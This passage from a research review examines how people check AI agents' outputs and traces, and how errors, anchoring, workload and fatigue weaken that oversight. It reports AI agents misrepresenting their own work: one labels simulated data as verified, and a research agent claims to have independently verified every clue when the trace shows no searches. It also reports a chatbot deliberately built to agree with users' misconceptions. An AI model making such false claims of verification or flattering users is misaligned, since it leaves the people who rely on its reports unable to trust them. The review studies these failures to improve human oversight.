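In another experiment, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a paper about an AI agent's research on proteins. Four reviewers who had the paper and the agent's code together reported 21 problems in an hour, only one of which matched a planted error. Four others also had the agent's full records and a second AI system that answered questions about them. This group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors.

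Some of the unmatched problems may have been real faults that the researchers hadn't planted, and groups of four are very small. Still, the more successful group had more material, so the difficulty may lie more in finding the relevant part of a record than in the record's size.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this dilemma. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web on a user's behalf.

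In the first study, participants had an agent run three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The paper doesn't name the model behind the agent. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

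In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching. The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

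The 10 out of 12 is a failure rate for the agent and the user together, so it doesn't show how often people accept wrong answers. The second study measured that more directly. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged outputs that the agent had already produced using GPT-4o. They saw each output with one of three kinds of summary, and could also open the full trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
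- A short text with citations described the result and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A list showed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
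| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The three kinds of summary differ little when the paper's percentages are converted to counts. The list beat the flowchart by six judgments on wrong outputs. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, only two of them with wrong outputs, so the list may have done better because the errors in its tasks were easier to catch. People spent longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), and this extra reading may have helped as much as the list did.

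For the third study, the researchers kept the full trace and added the list of requirements and assumptions, linking each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the original display and four with the new one. The agent now ran on GPT-5, and half of the outputs were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per output and could search the web freely.

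People judged 35 of 48 outputs correctly (73%) with the original display and 37 (77%) with the new one. The detailed results imply that people didn't catch any more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, and the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right outputs that had been rejected with the original one. People were faster at correctly rejecting outputs with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

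Its effect on confidence is more worrying.

| Display | Confidence in wrong outputs accepted (out of 7) | Confidence in right outputs accepted (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| New | 4.8 | 4.7 |

With the original display, people felt less sure about the wrong outputs they accepted than about the right ones, which gave them some warning. With the new display, that warning disappeared, and their confidence in the wrong outputs they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8. The comparison uses 11 wrongly accepted outputs per display, and the confidence interval for the rise only just excludes zero. The study needs repeating with more people, but designers should not assume that a clearer display makes users better judges.

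The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. An automatic version would have the same problem and might add new mistakes. On the other hand, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

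### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong output often said they did so because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same.

A good plan can still produce a wrong answer. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to find the adult and child prices, add up the cost of four visits and subtract the cost of the annual passes. A flowchart of this plan would look the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, so approving the flowchart wouldn't catch a guess.

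Suppose the process looks sensible for 95% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones. A user who was 80% confident in an output would become only 83% confident after seeing a sensible process, but would drop to 50% after seeing a strange one. So looking at the process can give a user good reason to reject an answer but little reason to accept one. Participants did catch some errors this way. One noticed, for example, that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required.

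Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong output because there was "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic, for example, would not reveal that one of the prices was a guess.

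In other experiments, explanations increased people's confidence or reliance without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral written explanation, but were no more accurate.

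### Plans, steps and diagrams

The layout of an explanation can also affect whether people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people examples of GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some examples. When the reasoning was in plain steps, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of the flawless examples. When it began with a plan, they located 57% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19% of the flawless examples. Even so, slightly more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than plain steps (22%).

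These examples had about four steps each, so they are weak evidence about agent traces with hundreds of steps. The formats also differed in length and wording. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, and so could compare a flawed version with a sound one.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 students could check solutions to school maths problems, shown either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays. Students found the faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive diagram, compared with 66% with text. They also correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong more often, 85.6% of the time compared with 73.5%. This is weaker evidence, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have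 scored 90%.

This result may differ from the poor one for flowcharts in the web-agent study because the maths diagram showed every number and operation, including the faulty step. The flowchart left out most of what the agent did at each step, so it could leave out the error too. The maths displays also had colour coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps, any of which might have helped.

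### Noticing what is missing

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people notice different kinds of error in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether someone had acted wrongly. The researchers had either left the reasoning intact or altered it by deleting an important step, making it contradict itself or adding an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system.

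| Reasoning | Reported an error | Missed the error and still agreed or trusted (appendix) | The same measure (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – | – |
| Step missing | 39% | 35–42% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 11–14% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 9–12% | 13% |

The figures in the third column come from the paper's appendix. One end of each range is for right verdicts and the other is for wrong ones. The main text gives a lower figure for missing steps, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Missing steps come out worst in both. Participants' signal detection sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for missing steps, compared with 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details.

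A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction, which gives the reader two statements to compare, or an invented detail, which can conflict with other evidence. To notice the omission, readers have to know what should be there and check whether the text includes it.

Readers also fill gaps in an argument without realising it. Suppose the outage report had argued that the update was to blame because it went live at 2:02 and orders stopped at 2:05. This argument assumes that nothing else important changed in those three minutes, which was false because the certificate had expired. But people often leave out obvious steps, so the engineer would probably supply the assumption automatically and never ask whether it was true.

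Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to count as an error. If so, the 39% understates how much people noticed. Participants were also judging moral questions, where they may have cared more about the verdict than the argument. When the reasoning was intact, only 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the expected answer, compared with 27% if it didn't. An engineer who already suspects the update may be similarly uncritical of a report that blames it.

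Missing steps were also harder for AI models to detect than other errors, and detection depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it detected 31% of the missing steps. When they first defined the three kinds of error, it detected 79%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but it also wrongly flagged half of the flawless examples. The researchers didn't test whether more specific questions would also help people.

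Information can also go missing between the trace and the report. Queen and colleagues had AI systems compare altered reports with the records behind them. One altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to test it. All three systems that checked it missed the omission. The evidence was still in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

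The agent left a whole source out of the outage report, not just a sentence. A list of requirements might have exposed the gap, but only if the agent had thought to include the payment connection. One participant in the web-agent study ranked this kind of list first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. The engineer would do better to write down which systems an order passes through before reading the report, then check which of them the agent had examined.

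### Length and the number of sources

Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of output volume. In the studies of agents' traces, they compared different displays or observed people working, and a longer trace usually differs from a shorter one in content as well as length.

Long reviews tire people, but longer reports should hide more errors even from readers who never lose concentration. If each claim in a report has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 100 claims has an 87% chance. An engineer with time to check 10 claims can check all of the first report but only a tenth of the second. On average, the longer report contains two errors, of which the engineer would examine only 0.2.

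The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to testing length directly. Longer explanations raised only readers' confidence, but they also contained reasons that the briefest answers lacked, so the effect may not be due to length alone.

Ding and colleagues, who found that five links raised trust no more than one, also found that people checked links more often when there were five. But participants looked at a link for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and more than half of the people who saw links never checked one. These answers were at most three sentences long. A research report with 80 links might get less checking per link, but this experiment can't show that.

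In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who built a game with a coding agent understood their code better when it had fewer lines and comments. People who reviewed each changed file also understood more than those who accepted changes automatically, though less than people who used a chatbot instead of an agent. The researchers didn't assign people to short or long code, so those who understood programming better may have asked for simpler code. These results are also about understanding code, which is not the same as finding errors in it.

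A direct test would put the same error in a one-page report and a 20-page report on the same outage, and give both groups of readers the same amount of time. The long report would need two versions, one padded with extra words and one with extra facts, because padding only makes the error harder to find, whereas extra facts also give readers more to check and might reveal the error.

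## How a missed error affects later steps

Once the engineer accepts that the update caused the outage, they no longer ask what stopped the orders. They ask which part of the update was at fault. To find out, they read the update's code and test results but not the payment connection's logs, which are irrelevant to the new question.

Suppose the engineer then discovers that the update shortened a time limit on the checkout page. The change is harmless, but it looks like something that could lose orders, so the engineer takes it as a second reason to blame the update, even though they found it only because they already blamed the update. They write in the incident record that the shorter time limit caused the outage. When the certificate next expires, a colleague asks an agent about the new outage. The agent finds the old record and presents the engineer's guess as fact, replying that a time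 limit caused the same problem last time.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for what happens when an AI agent makes an error in an early table, plan or hypothesis and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The results can be consistent throughout and still wrong, because the steps all rely on the same mistake.

### Errors over twelve steps

Suppose an investigation has 12 steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is

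1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

If the user catches and corrects half of the errors as they occur, each step leaves an error behind 2.5% of the time, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.975^12 = 26%

Participants in the silent-error study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved only 39% of the errors. If investigators corrected errors at that rate, the chance of at least one uncorrected error in the investigation would be 31%. Without any checking, the error rate at each step would have to be about 0.4% to bring that chance below 5%.

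This calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because many errors do no lasting harm. An agent that counts 20 test orders as real and overlooks 20 lost ones still gets the total right. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even failed runs often contain errors that the agent repaired or that made no difference. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs.

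Errors also cluster, so the assumption that they are independent is wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

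An agent with the software rates would get about 5% of its steps wrong in the long run, as in the simple calculation. But the errors would be spread differently over 12-step investigations, assuming that only the previous step affects the next one:

| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Investigations with at least one error | 46% | 32% |
| Average errors in each of those | 1.3 | 1.8 |

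Clustering means that fewer investigations go wrong, but more goes wrong in each of them.

A hard task can produce many wrong steps for unrelated reasons, so clusters of errors don't prove that one error causes the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers better evidence of cause. On simple, repetitive tasks, models made more errors when they could see their own past errors, and did better when they saw only their most recent turns. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. For assistants that reason first, a false premise may matter more than merely seeing earlier mistakes.

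An agent's recovery from a mistake depends heavily on feedback. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The software agents did not notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but failing tests often exposed it.

### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

A false premise can be corrected if something contradicts it and someone notices. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in the traces of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents try to answer research questions. For each run, a separate instance of the AI model Claude read the whole trace and filled in a 38-field form, recording where the earliest error behind the failure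 entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| Trace contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| No agent acted on that evidence | 60 of those 68 (88%) |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| A response fully removed the error | 0 of 95 |

In 41 of the 60 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The shop engineer would do the same by ruling out one file in the update and moving on to the next.

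The researchers checked little of Claude's coding by hand, which is a serious weakness. They could compare part of it with existing human labels, which mark the decisive mistake in each of the 88 Who&When runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs. It placed the origin earlier in 37 runs and later in 11, and the researchers reviewed those 11 themselves. An earlier origin doesn't necessarily contradict the human label, since a false belief can enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

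The 88% also doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because it comes from a study of failed runs. Agents that act on such evidence are more likely to succeed, and the study leaves those successes out. Zhao and colleagues compare successful runs with failed ones, which is fairer. They found that agents responded to at least one sign of error before it was too late in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

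The outage would belong with the 27 runs whose traces contained no contrary evidence, because the agent never opened the logs that recorded the refused connections.

### Right answers with false claims of verification

An error can also survive in an investigation that reaches the right answer. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs in which agents searched for answers to difficult questions. The agents ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent systems. The researchers divided the trace of each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as finding a source or choosing between candidates. Two AI models suggested which stretches contained errors, and two human experts checked the suggestions against the trace and corrected them.

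At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. In one successful run, the agent had to find the title of an essay on a 19th-century war. One clue was that its author later gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad. The main agent handed part of the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given the talks. The trace shows no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim and added that it had confirmed the author's education and the essay's acknowledgments. Its final report gave the correct title and stated that it had independently verified every clue.

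The log may have omitted the missing searches, but even then the listed talks would not have supported the claim. This error would not affect someone who wanted only the title, but someone writing a profile of the historian might copy the seven talks into it, believing that the agent had checked them. The correct title would also make the agent look more reliable than it was. When the researchers asked AI models to find errors in this trace, many found none, and the researchers suspect that the correct answer influenced the models.

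### Where a check is worth most

In a 12-step chain, an error at step 2 can spoil ten later steps, while an error at step 11 can spoil only one. If both steps take equally long to check, checking step 2 is usually more useful.

Errors also tend to occur early. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. An AI model drafted the labels for each run, and two people reviewed them. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The agent could no longer recover by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without a message at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place and didn't get an error message until step 23.

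The most common cause of failure, at 31%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. The most wasteful behaviour followed a wrong diagnosis. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent detected a problem but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after recovery had become impossible. The engineer searching for a bug in an update that has none is in much the same position.

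Traces of research agents suggest that an agent's choices between candidates need more checking than its searches. Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in 60.5% of the stretches in which agents chose between candidates, and in 2.9% of those in which they searched for information. Part of this gap exists because the definition of an error excluded failed searches and tentative guesses. The definition is still useful to users, because a guess does little harm until someone starts to rely on it.

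In one of the failed runs, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of clues. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking most of them. One clue concerned the year the loser turned professional, but the agent matched it to the year for the winner, Zhao Xintong. It also searched for details about the referee to make this match fit, when it should have looked for another match. Checking the final against all the clues as soon as it came up would have made the later searches unnecessary. In the outage, the time to make such a check was after the report named the update and before the engineer opened its code.

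An early check won't prevent every failure. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues determined their step numbers in hindsight from older models' runs, and "past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover. A user who adds new evidence might still rescue the run.

Checking the final answer is a poor way to find an error because the steps just before it may all be sound. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step was correct in itself. An engineer who reviewed only the end of the investigation would see a real time limit, an accurate description of it and a sensible repair.

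A bad result may show that something went wrong without showing where. The best of six AI models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. People have similar trouble. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. After a poor score, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the result. The game lasted at most seven minutes, but an engineer reviewing several days' work would have many more decisions to consider.

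### Anchoring on an early hypothesis

The error rates for agents come from runs in which no user stepped in. A user might correct the mistakes in such a run, but people tend to give too much weight to what they learn first, which psychologists call anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates this from confirmation bias, which distorts how people search for evidence and judge it. An engineer could show both biases by starting out too sure that the update is to blame and then reading only its code.

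The best evidence that an early label affects a real investigation comes from medicine and doesn't involve AI. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. Before a doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and 4% of these notes mentioned heart failure. All of the patients had the condition, so the mention gave the doctor little new information. A blood clot in the lungs can also cause shortness of breath, and it requires different tests.

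| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

These figures are adjusted for differences between the patients. The two groups turned out to have clots about equally often, so lower risk doesn't seem to justify the lower rate of testing. But the nurses didn't write the notes at random. They may have seen signs that the database lacks, or patients may have told both nurse and doctor that their heart was the problem. The difference in diagnoses during the visit is also based on very few patients, since only about two in the first group were diagnosed then.

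AI output can act as an anchor too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. The experts' estimates improved overall, so this influence wasn't necessarily a mistake. Each image was a separate task, so the experiment doesn't show how an anchor affects later steps.

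Two experiments resemble an investigation more closely, because people worked through a problem in conversation with an assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices look for faults in machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that supported the user's mistaken ideas about the cause and one that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, people kept more of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs, but 71% of participants noticed no difference between the two chatbots.

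The researchers had built that chatbot to agree, but an ordinary assistant can also repeat a user's mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank survival equipment on their own and then discuss their rankings with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people had chosen, the more wrong items the assistant recommended. People whose errors reappeared in its advice also did worse in the end. The people and the model may have misjudged some items independently, so copying may not fully explain these results.

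The same thing could happen if the shop engineer asked the assistant to find the bug in the update that stopped the orders. The request falsely assumes that the update was the cause, so any suspicious line of code the assistant found would look like confirmation. This is another reason to ask a fresh session what stopped the orders, without mentioning the update.

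## Workload, fatigue and time pressure

Starting a fresh session and reading a second report take time and attention, and an engineer may have little of either during an outage. Customers are complaining, other alarms are sounding, a manager wants to know when orders will resume, and the engineer may already have worked a full day.

These pressures often occur together, but they weaken checking in different ways. The six-minute check described earlier catches 60% of errors and saves an expected 10.8 minutes. Workload divides attention, so an engineer who reads the logs while answering messages might catch only 30% of errors. The check would then save 5.4 minutes, less than the six it takes. Time pressure makes each minute spent checking matter more. If the shop values a minute during the outage as much as two minutes of work the next day, the check takes the equivalent of 12 minutes, more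 than the 10.8 it saves. Fatigue reduces effort over a session, so a tired engineer may skip a check that is still worthwhile or give up halfway through the log.

### Doing several things at once

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reports the classic experiment on workload. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings for faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

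After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were missing far more of its failures than people whose automation changed in reliability. In a second experiment, people only had to watch the engine readings, and they detected the failures well whether or not the reliability changed. Constant reliability therefore led people to miss more failures only when they had other work to do, probably because nothing drew their attention back to the engine readings.

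An engineer who supervises three agents while answering customers is in a similar position, and an assistant that is right 97% of the time is very steady. But the comparison is limited because the flight task required people to catch faults as they happened, whereas the outage report stays on the screen and the engineer could read it properly once the messages stopped.

### The extra work of checking

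An assistant can reduce a person's workload by doing part of the job, but it can also add to it by producing output that someone has to check. Fan, Liu and colleagues measured both effects, according to *When Help Hurts* (2026), CHI 2026 map's review of their paper of the same name. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant offered suggestions inside the code, answered in a chat window or took requests in a structured format. All three versions used the same language model, so that only the way people used the assistant differed.

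People with an AI assistant had a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code, but they also had to check and repair what it produced. The researchers measured this extra work with an index of "verification load", which combined signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switches and the time before people first compiled their code. Verification load partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

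The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The researchers also observed verification load rather than assigning it, so a hard task might have caused both the extra checking and the stress. Nearly all of the evidence comes from a single session.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured the demand on people's attention more directly. They had 20 computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with the chatbot Gemini open on a second screen. After each program, the students answered four questions about it without AI. Meanwhile, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they had to press a button in response. People press more slowly when their main task takes up more attention, which is why researchers use this method to study distracted drivers.

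Students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. They were 12.7% slower while reading and still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. The researchers left out the periods when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the difference. Students scored almost the same with AI (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23).

Despite the paper's title, the students did not report that the AI made the work feel easier. Their ratings of workload and difficulty did not detectably differ, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest difference. The result suggests that people can work harder without noticing, so an engineer who doesn't feel overloaded may still have less attention left for the next check.

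Slower reactions may reflect careful use, since some students checked Gemini's explanation against their own reading of the code, which takes effort. Roughly a quarter relied on the explanation instead of reading the code. White and colleagues suggest that AI use left students with a weaker understanding of the program, so they had to work harder on the questions. But most students scored close to the maximum, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

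The lower workload in the study by Fan and colleagues and the higher workload in the Java study may both be real. A coding assistant can spare people from writing code, but people in the Java study still had to read the program, and the AI's explanation gave them more to read. An engineer checking an outage report against the logs is doing something closer to the Java task.

Being responsible for the result adds more work. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner who is accountable for AI output described reading it line by line and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." The practitioner also felt pressure to do more because AI made more possible. If a company assigns more work because output is faster, the time the assistant saves won't go into checking.

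### A proposal to match review to capacity

One response is to give people less to review when they are busy. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose such a system for submarines. The crew member who operates the combat system would also watch a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand connected devices. AI would investigate unusual events on this network and write out its reasoning for the crew member to check.

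Security teams on land already receive more alerts than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% to be false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real, and a team that chose at random which ones to handle would miss about 510 of them. Teams don't choose at random, but they may learn to ignore a whole type of alert because it is usually false.

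Most systems choose what to show people using the model's estimate of how risky or uncertain each case is. Conklin and colleagues would also estimate how much the reviewer can handle, using data a submarine already records. They would count the crew's load as high when, for example, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. They would also count longer traces as more work to review.

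As workload rose, the system would show the crew member fewer low-value cases, and for some cases it would show only a single risky step for a quick check. If outside connections made an attack more likely, it would show more cases again. It could also send difficult cases to experts on shore, but only when the submarine could communicate.

The design is untested. Its central idea is that conditions on board predict how well people review AI output, which Conklin and colleagues describe as a hypothesis. They also recognise that handling more cases automatically could encourage the crew to approve the rest without thought. To counter this, they would log every case the crew didn't see and occasionally require people to review one.

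A more basic problem is that the system would still depend on the AI's own signs of uncertainty to judge risk. The outage report gave no sign of doubt about the update, so a similar system in the shop might approve the report automatically just when the engineer was busiest. It would be safer to use the same idea to postpone routine reports until the shop was running again.

### Fatigue over a long session

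Fatigue can't fully explain the results of the flight simulation. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than people whose automation didn't, though both groups worked equally long on the same tasks. The second group had probably stopped looking for failures because they had seen little reason to look, and a rest would not necessarily have changed that.

Evidence that fatigue itself makes people miss AI errors is thin, and much of it is self-reported. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, asked 1,054 students at three Philippine universities about using AI for their studies. The researchers grouped 72 responses with the statement "I feel mentally exhausted after checking so many outputs" and 41 with a complaint about rereading because the AI gave different answers. From such accounts they built a model in which AI first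 saves effort, then takes on more tasks, and eventually causes strain that weakens study habits.

The counts don't show how common AI fatigue is, because several of the questions assumed it existed. One asked in what ways frequent AI use had "negatively affected" the student's habits, motivation or focus. The study didn't follow the students over time or test whether tired students accepted more errors.

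Workplace reports have similar limits. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) argues that repeated prompting and evaluation tire software engineers. A *Harvard Business Review* article, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, links mental strain from AI to decision fatigue and more employee errors. Strain may cause errors, but errors also create stressful work, and difficult jobs may produce both. The same study found that workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores, but not lower mental fatigue.

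Short experiments can hide fatigue because people learn as they go. In the silent-error study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more errors in the second round, after seeing their earlier mistakes. A proper test of fatigue would last a full working day, place similar errors at random times, and compare people who had taken breaks with people who hadn't.

The timing of fatigue also matters in a long investigation. Suppose each of 12 steps has a 5% chance of error, and an error that the user misses spoils every later step. The table compares two people who each catch half of the errors on average, counting the damage from each error separately.

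| Errors caught in steps 1–6 | Errors caught in steps 7–12 | Expected later steps spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 |

Fatigue does more harm early in an investigation than late in it, because more work depends on the early steps. If an outage begins at the end of a shift, the engineer will diagnose the cause when they are most tired. A colleague who takes over the next morning should therefore check that diagnosis before continuing the repair.

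### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested time pressure in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as part of a series of studies on how people use AI answers. Participants answered seven questions for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

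In the first study, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People without AI got 46% of the questions right. People with access to GPT-4o got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% right when its answers were wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

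Access to AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who received wrong AI answers on more questions were not detectably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The term describes how the person arrived at an answer, so it can apply even when the answer is right, whereas automation bias refers to particular errors. An engineer who sees the refused connections and still blames the update shows automation bias. An engineer who copies the report's conclusion without thinking about the cause shows cognitive surrender, and this would be true even if the report had correctly blamed the certificate.

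Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it. They also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

The studies recorded people's answers, not their reasoning, so they can't show directly who had stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave classed people as surrendering whenever they followed a wrong answer. But people often come up with the AI's wrong answers on their own, and participants without AI got 54% of the questions wrong. Some people who followed the AI had probably made the same mistake already. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% therefore measures the harm from the AI's errors better than the 80% surrender rate does.

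### A time limit, then payment and feedback

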